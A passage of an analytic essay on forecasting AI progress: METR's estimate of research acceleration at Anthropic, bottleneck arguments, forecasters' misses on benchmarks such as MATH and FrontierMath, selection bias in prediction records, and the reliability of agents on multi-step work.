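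Kwa then used a standard economic formula in which coding and other work can partly replace each other. If coding originally took half of a researcher's time, their output is multiplied by the square root of the increase in code, or 2.8. Making substitution considerably easier or harder barely changed the result, but allowing for verbose code changes it more. A rough figure from an earlier METR experiment is that AI takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job. If that is right, the version of the model that separates important code from trivial code gives a multiplier of about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5, not counting any help from AI with work other than coding.

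Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, which need computing power. Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

speed of progress = (researchers' speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With no extra computing power, researchers who worked 2.8 times as fast would produce progress 1.8 times as fast, and researchers who worked ten times as fast would produce it 3.5 times as fast. Each further gain in researchers' speed adds less than the one before, although there is no fixed limit on the total speedup, as there is in Amdahl's law.

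A forecaster who chooses a much smaller exponent for researchers is assuming a severe bottleneck, and Anthropic seems to have done this. In April 2026 it estimated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was observing. Its staff had reported a gain of about fourfold, so doubling progress would take a gain of about fortyfold. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this estimate in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. By his formula, a fortyfold gain would make progress in algorithms more than seven times as fast. Even if algorithms accounted for only half of overall progress and the other half did not speed up, overall progress would be more than four times as fast.

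### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. For the assessment, a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the figures in detail.

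METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, a condition that news reports could easily omit. AP (2026), for example, summarised the finding as Anthropic "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

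The main public measurement of acceleration is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Some acceleration seems likely, but a determined sceptic could look at the public data alone and still doubt that it is twofold.

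METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speedup, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

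Outsiders cannot check that last finding. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the material removed. METR took no payment from Anthropic and disclosed the redactions, both reasons to trust its judgment. But readers still have to take its word on bottlenecks, the question that matters most for extending the trend.

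The result surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling implies such a large effect on researchers. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training computing power. If each used to contribute half, and only algorithms sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

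(3 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 2

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the pace of progress by speeding up researchers alone requires them to work nine times as fast (3 squared). Cotra gets fourfold with less demanding assumptions. Sustaining the faster pace requires a larger speedup because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough figure for today is tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

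The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because people judge their own speedup poorly. In a 2025 METR experiment, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa's July estimate also suggests a lower figure. On Greenblatt's formula, researchers who work 2.5 times as fast improve algorithms 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms account for half of progress, overall progress is 1.3 times as fast, which is the bottom of METR's range. Kwa counted only help with coding, and models improved between July and October, but the gap is large enough that other causes are worth considering.

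Nostalgebraist proposes that OpenAI and Anthropic may each have had a single speedup when they adopted reinforcement learning on a large scale, with Anthropic's coming later. The doubling of the index's slope in 2024 came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speedup, because the agents available in 2024 were too weak. This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI assistance mattered in late 2025. If it is right, Anthropic's progress will continue at the new pace without accelerating again, so the next year of scores should help to test it.

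Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points instead to the computing power used for experiments. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, explain that a company runs many smaller experiments and trains models it never releases before a model's final training run. If its researchers work faster, it has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for those experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, for algorithms to improve three times as fast, researchers must work about seven times as fast if computing power for experiments stays on its old path, but only three times as fast if it rises to three times that level. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for such an increase reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below half.

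### Which bottleneck arguments survive

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) made a large update towards AI soon automating all of AI research, but only a moderate one towards this setting off an intelligence explosion.

His reason is that an explosion needs every link in a loop to hold: better AI has to supply more research labour, more labour has to produce more research, and more research has to produce better AI. The recent speedup is good evidence for the first link. On the second, Davidson thinks METR's result rules out the strong view, which he has seen economists endorse, that progress can go no faster than its slowest-growing input. If that view were right, faster labour should have made little difference while computing power grew at its old rate. But if Tadepalli is right that growth in computing power for experiments also sped up, METR's result is weaker evidence against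 that view than Davidson thinks.

He still takes two other arguments seriously. The first is that computing power could become a bottleneck later, when researchers are even faster. He always considered this the most plausible version of the bottleneck argument. The second is that progress in algorithms may depend on ever larger training runs, because some improvements appear only at a new scale. A company that automated its researchers but could not get more chips might then run out of useful discoveries.

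A company can double its overall speed with AI and still be close to a bottleneck. Suppose AI cannot speed up 30% of the company's work. By Amdahl's law, the overall speedup then cannot exceed about 3.3, and it reaches 2 once the other 70% goes 3.5 times as fast. Up to that point managers might see no obvious bottleneck, yet only a further factor of about 1.7 would remain. A twofold speedup therefore rules out only limits below 2.

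However, the ceiling on the overall speedup can rise if AI learns to do more of the work. If the share of work that AI doesn't speed up falls from 30% to 3%, the ceiling rises from 3.3 times to 33 times. A sceptic who relies on Amdahl's law has to explain why people will keep doing the remaining work, since that share is an input to the law.

### Past claims of a limit

Some predicted limits on AI proved wrong because a new method made them irrelevant. In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne argued that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. As Erdil recounts, deep learning overturned this within a decade, since neural networks can perform tasks that nobody knows how to write rules for. Frey and Osborne also expected computers to do best where success is easy to measure. That prediction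 has held up rather well, but because measurable success makes reinforcement learning easier, a reason they did not foresee.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the best-known claim in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in March 2022. He argued that making neural networks larger would not make them reason reliably, and that the field needed hybrids of networks and symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. As a forecast of stalled progress, this failed badly. GPT-4 appeared a year later, and by November 2026 models were finishing software tasks that take a person a working week. Marcus also gave no date or measurement for the "wall", so he could always say it was still ahead.

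He was right about several things. The scaling laws relating a network's performance to its size are observations that might stop holding, and they do not measure understanding directly. Leading models still make confident mistakes. They also now write and run ordinary programs to check their work, which makes them hybrids of a kind, although the networks learned to do this largely through more of the training he doubted.

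In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters quoted OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the stage at which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it was a modest improvement for such a large model.

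The reporters seem to have been right that returns to pre-training were diminishing at that time. Reuters also described the method replacing it, which was to let models compute for longer before answering. Commentators wrongly concluded from the diminishing returns to one method that AI as a whole had stalled. On nostalgebraist's reading of the index, the pace of progress at the frontier roughly doubled at about the time these reports appeared.

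Assuming that a replacement will always arrive in time is also a mistake. AI research went through years of reduced funding and slow progress in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, even though researchers had plenty of ideas for getting around the obstacles. Past failures of "wall" forecasts are a reason to doubt the next one, but how much to doubt it should depend on whether anyone can name a replacement and show that it works.

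### What a bottleneck claim must answer

Anyone who claims a limit should be able to answer the questions below. A forecaster who extends a trend should ask them too, for every input the trend depends on.

- Which input is scarce, and for whom? A shortage for the world may not yet be one for Anthropic.
- How fast does the input need to grow for the trend to continue, and how fast is it growing?
- When does the limit bind?
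- What could replace the input, and does the replacement have a limit of its own?
- Does progress then stop, or does it continue at a lower rate?
- What result, by what date, would show that the claim was wrong?

*METR Time Horizons* handles bottlenecks well. It forecasts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning runs out of room to take a larger share of computing power. It does not expect progress to stop, since horizons were growing about threefold a year before 2024. The forecast is weakest on what might replace reinforcement learning as a source of faster progress. A new method could arrive, as reinforcement learning did, and faster research by AI might help to find one. In November 2026 horizons were still growing about tenfold a year. If they are still doing so at the end of 2027, the forecast will have failed.

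## Expecting less than the trend implies

A forecaster who finds no bottleneck should expect the trend to continue, at least for a while. Over the past five years, many forecasters expected less, and AI progress exceeded their forecasts. Some assumed that a burst of fast progress would slow to its earlier rate. Some treated each extra point in a percentage score as equally hard to gain. Others concluded that AI would not do something soon because it could not do it yet, without estimating how fast AI was improving. These errors tend to attract less criticism than hype does because low forecasts sound prudent.

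### Falling back to an older rate

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or progress would return to the earlier, slower trend. His forecasts were often about halfway between the two, but AI stayed on the faster trend.

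Splitting the difference costs more than it seems to. Suppose the best system has a time horizon of one hour, and a forecaster wants the horizon 20 months later. The older trend doubles every seven months, the recent one every four, and the compromise every five and a half:

Older trend: 2^(20/7) = 7.2 hours

Compromise: 2^(20/5.5) = 12.4 hours

Recent trend: 2^(20/4) = 32 hours

If the recent trend continues, the compromise is too low by a factor of 2.6.

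Forecasters are sometimes right to expect an unusually high rate to fall. A footballer who scores far more goals than usual in one season will probably score fewer in the next, because part of the good season was luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it applies when the underlying average has not changed. In AI the average rate of progress had probably risen, because companies had begun to train reasoning models. Anyone who expected the old rate to return needed to say which cause of the faster progress would run out, as Kokotajlo did with spending on reinforcement learning.

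### What a percentage point is worth

Todd's other admission is that he had not fully appreciated how a steady trend looks in percentage scores. A system that goes from 2% to 4% on a benchmark still fails almost everything, but it solves twice as many problems as before. The logarithm of the odds, which METR uses in its curve for time horizons, gives a better idea of the size of such steps:

log-odds of a score p = ln(p / (1 − p))

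From 2% to 4%: ln(0.04/0.96) − ln(0.02/0.98) = 0.71

From 10% to 20%: ln(0.20/0.80) − ln(0.10/0.90) = 0.81

From 10% to 12%: ln(0.12/0.88) − ln(0.10/0.90) = 0.20

On the log-odds scale, the step from 2% to 4% is nearly as large as the step from 10% to 20%, and about three and a half times as large as the step from 10% to 12%. If a score has just risen from 2% to 4% in a year, a forecaster who adds two points a year will predict 12% after four more years. A forecaster who instead repeats the log-odds gain of 0.71 each year will predict 42%.

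The log-odds scale makes sense if a benchmark has a few very easy problems, a few very hard ones and many in between. A steadily improving system then gains few points at first, many in the middle and few again near the top. Going from 96% to 98% is also a step of 0.71 on this scale. A plain logarithm works about as well for low scores, but it fails for high ones because a score of 60% cannot double.

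These patterns don't always hold. If many of a benchmark's problems are about equally hard, scores will jump once systems reach that level. Mistakes in the answer key can keep the best possible score below 100%, and lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test keep the lowest scores above 0%. The log-odds of a 0% score are minus infinity, so forecasters have no trend to extend on a test where every system still scores 0%.

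### Contest problems, 2021 to 2023

The best early evidence comes from forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley commissioned in August 2021. The group had created MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics contests. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025, with a prize pool of $5,000 per question.

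Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022. The result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark, and somewhat slower on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberately misleading pictures.

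The forecasters underestimated progress on MATH because they expected far too slow a rate, not because they misread percentages. They also predicted a score of just over 50% for 2025, which seemed surprisingly high to Steinhardt. Their forecasts rise by roughly 0.7 in log-odds each year, which is sensibly close to a straight line on the better scale. The actual score rose by 2.6 in log-odds in less than a year.

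But the timing of one paper determined how bad these forecasts looked. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and Google released the result on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had released it a day later, the forecasts would have been slightly too optimistic. Results from one benchmark on one date are therefore weak evidence about any forecaster's method.

Steinhardt also considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Lifland, who took part, thought that without this limit he would have given high scores more weight, but that 50.3% would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026, with no limit on the distribution's shape. The score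 reached in June 2022 was around the group's 75th percentile for 2026.

Others had expected even less. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them the benchmark was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what machine learning could do. This was true of the systems that existed then, but within about a year it was useless as a forecast.

Forecasts improved after people had seen the surprise. Steinhardt registered his own for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. But Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. At one point their median for the following June was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%.

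In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked superforecasters and AI experts to make forecasts and debate their differences. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for the top 2024 score on the MATH benchmark was only 55%, at about the time Minerva scored 50.3%. Steinhardt thinks they had not foreseen Minerva. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts, and the AI experts' final median was 80%.

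Steinhardt could not yet grade forecasts for 2024, so he compared them with newer Metaculus forecasts. These gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' final 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. For the AI experts, the chances were 15% and 30%. A calibrated forecaster should expect results above their 95th percentile 5% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites the institute's later finding, from September 2025, that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading-comprehension test.

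### The LEAP panel and FrontierMath

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has questioned experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the first three surveys, with 339 experts from companies, universities and policy organisations. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote out their reasons, so their errors are unlikely to be due to carelessness.

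One question was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. The median expert expected AI to score 75% in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts gave a median forecast of 90% or higher. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts across the panel's questions as a whole.

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast scores of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The best score was then already 19 points above the experts' median forecast for 2030, more than four years before the end of that year.

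The log-odds scale explains only part of this. OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% in December 2024, so the rise to 40% during 2025 was a gain of 0.75 in log-odds. Continuing at that rate for nine months would have given about 54% in September 2026. The rise from 40% to 94% was a gain of 3.2, more than four times the gain in all of 2025. A forecaster who read the scores correctly and extended the trend would still have been 40 points too low.

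Some of that jump may come from a change in the test. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In the worst case, every one of those errors had caused the old version to mark a right answer wrong. A system that scores 94% on the corrected test would then have scored about 55% on the old one:

0.94 × 0.58 = 0.55

In that case, the log-odds line would have been about right, and we still wouldn't know whether the experts' 75% was right. Such a large effect is unlikely, since not every error changes the answer. Even 55% is far above Todd's 32%, so his forecast was too low on either version.

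On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd, who had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025. The 33% and 53% scores may refer to different sets of problems, because the benchmark's problems change over time. By either score, AI reached the experts' 2030 figure about five years early.

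Forecasts of other quantities were also low. Most panelists expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached it in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies had $100 billion by July. In response to such results, both experts and superforecasters on the panel raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

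### The mathematics that was decades away

Forecasts were furthest off in research mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to be able to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals in 22 years (2045) and solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years (2050), according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The next survey, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents, and Todd gives its median for a famous open problem as about 2054, later than the 2023 survey's date despite another year of progress.

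The LEAP panel was bolder. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median for 2027 was only 10%, and Todd's own figure was 7%.

In May 2026 AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a flat plane can be exactly one unit apart. One contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal in the field, "without any hesitation". Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that on 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow. According to Todd, nobody had formally validated that solution by late October. Three days after the announcement,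 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, declared that language models could "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", in a statement that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is also a Millennium Prize problem. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mowshowitz,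 in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The LEAP question counts substantial help from AI, so 2054 now looks decades too late, even though a strict reader might say that AI did not quite solve the problem itself.

In 2024 AI had not solved any famous open problem, so forecasters' mistake in mathematics cannot have come from assuming a return to an older rate. Nor could anyone have plotted the log-odds of a score of zero. The remaining explanation is that forecasters inferred "will not soon" from "cannot yet". For example, *The Mathematician's Assistant* (August 2025) describes the resolution of major conjectures as "a distant prospect", and in the same sentence acknowledges that AI's progress on difficult problems had accelerated significantly. The expected wait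 should have depended on how fast that progress was. A month earlier, Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, had been one of the few people to predict rapid success in mathematics. According to Todd, Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd had a better reason for his 7%. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and having a new idea. That doubt about construct validity was fair in 2025. But a forecaster who suspects a gap also has to estimate how long AI will take to cross it, and the best available guide was how long the earlier steps had taken. AI went from under 7% on MATH in 2021 to a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and gold in 2025. The step to research might have taken longer than either of those, but a date of 2054 means it would take about three decades.

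Some mathematicians thought that AI could find only proofs that need a short series of hints. The contributor who praised the unit distance paper asked whether that would still be true two years later, and could see no reason it would be unless AI were fundamentally less efficient than people at searching for hints. The contributor bet that progress was not about to plateau. This approach to a present limit was useful because it identified the condition under which the limit would last.

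People who follow AI closely made similar mistakes. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) discusses its author's January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By August she thought the prediction had clearly failed, though the case was more ambiguous on closer inspection.

Still, these misses reflect less badly on the forecasters than a list of them suggests. A median of 2054 leaves some chance of 2026, and an expert who gave 10% by 2027 allowed for the possibility. The misses are also related, because better reasoning models raised scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro and also helped to solve open problems. One large surprise therefore appears several times in the record.

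### Forecasts that were too high

A survey of forecasts for 2025 gives a more mixed picture. It had 421 respondents, who answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The starting scores below for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

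| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 too high | 0.55 too high |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 too low | 0.03 too low |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 too low | 0.57 too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 too low | 1.03 too low |

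The errors on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified were in opposite directions. The OSWorld error looks nearly twice as large in percentage points, but the two are almost the same size in log-odds. On a fifth benchmark, METR's RE-Bench, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13.

Forecasters who expected too much on SWE-bench Verified argued that companies were working hard to improve their scores on it, and that scores usually rise quickly on the steep part of an S-shaped curve. But a score of 72% is past the steepest part. Going from 72% to 88% takes a gain of about 1.0 in log-odds, while the same 16 points between 42% and 58% take only 0.65. So treating all percentage points as equal can make forecasts too high near the top of a scale, just as it makes them too low near the bottom. Epoch AI found the shortfall slightly puzzling and thought it might be due to chance.

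On Cybench, by contrast, some respondents did not extend the existing trend. They just remarked that the benchmark seemed hard, and treated its difficulty at the time as a forecast of future scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest that their models were dangerous, which was a reasonable guess but turned out to be wrong.

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate in large part because of its timing. Before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the best score was 2%, and *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was below the 24% o3 then scored. Forecasts made in early December were therefore proved too low within weeks, and respondents raised theirs after the announcement. The jump from 2% to 24% was a gain of 2.7 in log-odds, and 2025 added only 0.8, so people who answered in January had already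 seen most of the progress.

Other people overreacted to the same news. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), 15 forecasters had a median of 65.7% in early 2025. The middle half of their distribution was 52% to 78.5%, entirely above the result. Their error in log-odds was 1.03, as large as the error on Cybench but in the opposite direction. *AI 2027* was also too fast overall, since Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that actual progress was 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace.

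The survey's respondents did worst on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, and the total was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the correct one was about $6.4 billion, and that respondents typically assumed growth of two to three times a year:

6.4 × 3 = $19.2 billion

Revenue grew 4.8-fold, so even the higher growth rate would have been far too low. But respondents overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and about 0.6% did.

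Longer forecasting records can also look balanced. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers gave dates for 32 specific milestones, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed those forecasts and concluded that, overall, the researchers had got progress "just right". The review predates reasoning models and all of the results in mathematics.

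### How the choice of forecasts decides the verdict

In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger marked one of five settled forecasts as correct. In October, Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI. Both can be right because they chose very different forecasts to assess.

AI Forecast Ledger logs what it calls the "loudest public predictions" about AI. Loud predictions are usually extreme, so most would fail even if the average forecaster were well calibrated. Only five of the site's forecasts have been resolved, and even if those were a random sample, one success would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. Another six are still open, with later deadlines. As in the old collection of AI predictions that AI Impacts examined, the forecasts with the boldest dates come due first.

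Three of the four misses also concern work: agents joining the workforce, AI writing 90% of code, and Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists. The one success, Yudkowsky's bet on the Mathematical Olympiad, was about a test. Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that it would outperform radiologists within five years. The site grades his forecast by employment, and the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That is good evidence against his advice, but it doesn't show whether software reads scans better than people do.

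The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) goes further and collects only predictions that have failed or are still open, so its success rate is zero by design. It lists two failed predictions by Yudkowsky about superhuman AI but doesn't mention that he won his bet. It also includes Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 forecast that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. A computer beat the champion in 1997, 29 years after their deadline, but the archive lists their forecast alongside predictions that have never come true.

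Todd's comparison has the opposite bias. Benchmark forecasts are easy to score, and companies work hard to raise scores on well-known benchmarks, so a record made up of benchmarks favours forecasts of fast progress. Todd does include some slower-moving measures, such as GDP and employment. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on either by now, and he considers that correct. Nardo finds a similar divide in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026), which reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*. Most of the scenario's technical forecasts held up, including chatbots that reason in written notes and then become agents, but most of its political and cultural ones did not, such as an internet split into separate ideological versions.

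Scoring forecasts before their deadline adds another bias. If an expert says that AI will score 75% by 2030, a high score in 2026 can show that the forecast was too slow, but no result can show that it was too fast until 2030. Todd's two clear misses were both too slow. The forecast he thinks may be too high, $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, still had two months left when he wrote. This bias must explain some of the lopsidedness in the LEAP results. It cannot explain the size of the misses, because a score of 94% came years early no matter when the forecast is scored.

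Records of AI's successes in mathematics are also affected by selection. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) examined papers that made substantial use of AI and found 717 records of named open problems. Of these, 103 were still open and 93 were partly resolved, which suggests a success rate of over 70%. But mathematicians rarely write papers about failed attempts. Epoch AI's list of open problems avoids this bias because it includes the problems that AI fails to solve. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026 AI had solved ten of the list's 49 problems, five alone and five with human help. It also claims that AI can solve a typical well-defined research problem 90% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with ten out of 49, even if the list contains unusually hard problems.

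A complete record of forecasts is more informative than a selection of highlights. The annual State of AI Report's *Predictions* page grades all of the report's past forecasts and finds that the misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. The page marks this as a miss, although it later came true. It defends the one-year limit on the ground that a forecast with no deadline cannot be wrong about timing.

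The survey for 2025 came closest to a fair test of method. Its organisers chose the questions in advance and graded the answers at the deadline, whether or not AI had done well. The respondents were volunteers with unusually high expectations of AI, so their results are weak evidence about forecasters in general. But if even their forecasts were too low on Cybench and revenue, early scoring cannot explain all the low forecasts on the LEAP panel.

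## Confusing success on tests with use at work

AI has often beaten forecasts of its test scores, while well-known forecasts about jobs have mostly come true late or not at all. Many people read a high score as a forecast about jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how engineers and businesspeople keep reposting METR's chart of time horizons, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. But the chart covers software tasks under test conditions and contains no data on jobs.

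Several things have to happen between a solved task and a lost job. For the translation agency, they would be:

- The system translates one long contract without a mistake.
- It does the same for almost every contract that comes in.
- The agency saves time or money by using it, even after paying someone to check the work and answer clients' questions.
- The agency dismisses its editors because it no longer needs anything they do.

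Evidence that an AI system can do a task is often weak evidence that it does the task reliably, and evidence of reliability is often weak evidence that it can replace a worker. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed, and it assumes that a person is still in charge. Readers who take "intern" to mean one fewer job opening have skipped the questions of how reliable the system is and how much supervision it needs.

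### Reliability over many steps

Suppose a job has 20 steps and an AI agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of getting through the whole job is:

0.95^20 = 36%

To finish 95% of such jobs, the agent would need to cut its error rate per step from 5% to about 0.3%. A forecaster who takes a score of 95% to mean the problem is nearly solved overlooks most of the remaining work.

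Correcting mistakes changes the result a lot. Suppose the agent notices 90% of its mistakes and retries the step with the same 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99.3% of the time, and the whole job 86% of the time. If the retry works only half the time, because whatever caused the first mistake is still there, the whole job succeeds only 57% of the time.

Whether an agent can catch its mistakes depends on the work. If a program crashes, the agent can see the error at once, fix it and run the program again. A badly worded clause in a contract may go unnoticed until there is a lawsuit. Some actions, such as sending a payment or deleting the only copy of a file, can't be undone even if the agent notices the mistake immediately.

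Long-range forecasts of AI at work can hide this problem. According to Fortune (2026), MIT researchers estimated that by 2029 most AI models would complete 80% to 95% of text-based tasks at a "minimally sufficient" standard. An office that handed over 20 such tasks a week would then get one to four unusable pieces of work, and someone would have to find them. The researchers warned that widespread automation could still be some way off where errors have serious consequences.

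Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured reliability on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photo have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four, which differ only in details such as names or layout within each family. Each model answered each question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers also used the six runs to calculate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in all. This chance averaged 85.8% for the same five models.

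The drop would have been much larger if all mistakes were independent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was right on 95.6% of single tries, so independent mistakes would have given 0.956^16, or 49%, but its actual figure was 80.5%. As on METR's tasks, a model tends to get the same question right every time or wrong every time. Across the different questions in a family, however, Gemini's mistakes were close to independent. It answered a question correctly all four times in 93.8% of cases, and 0.938^4 is 77%, only slightly below the actual 80.5%. This gives some support for multiplying probabilities across the different steps of a job, but not across repetitions of the same step.

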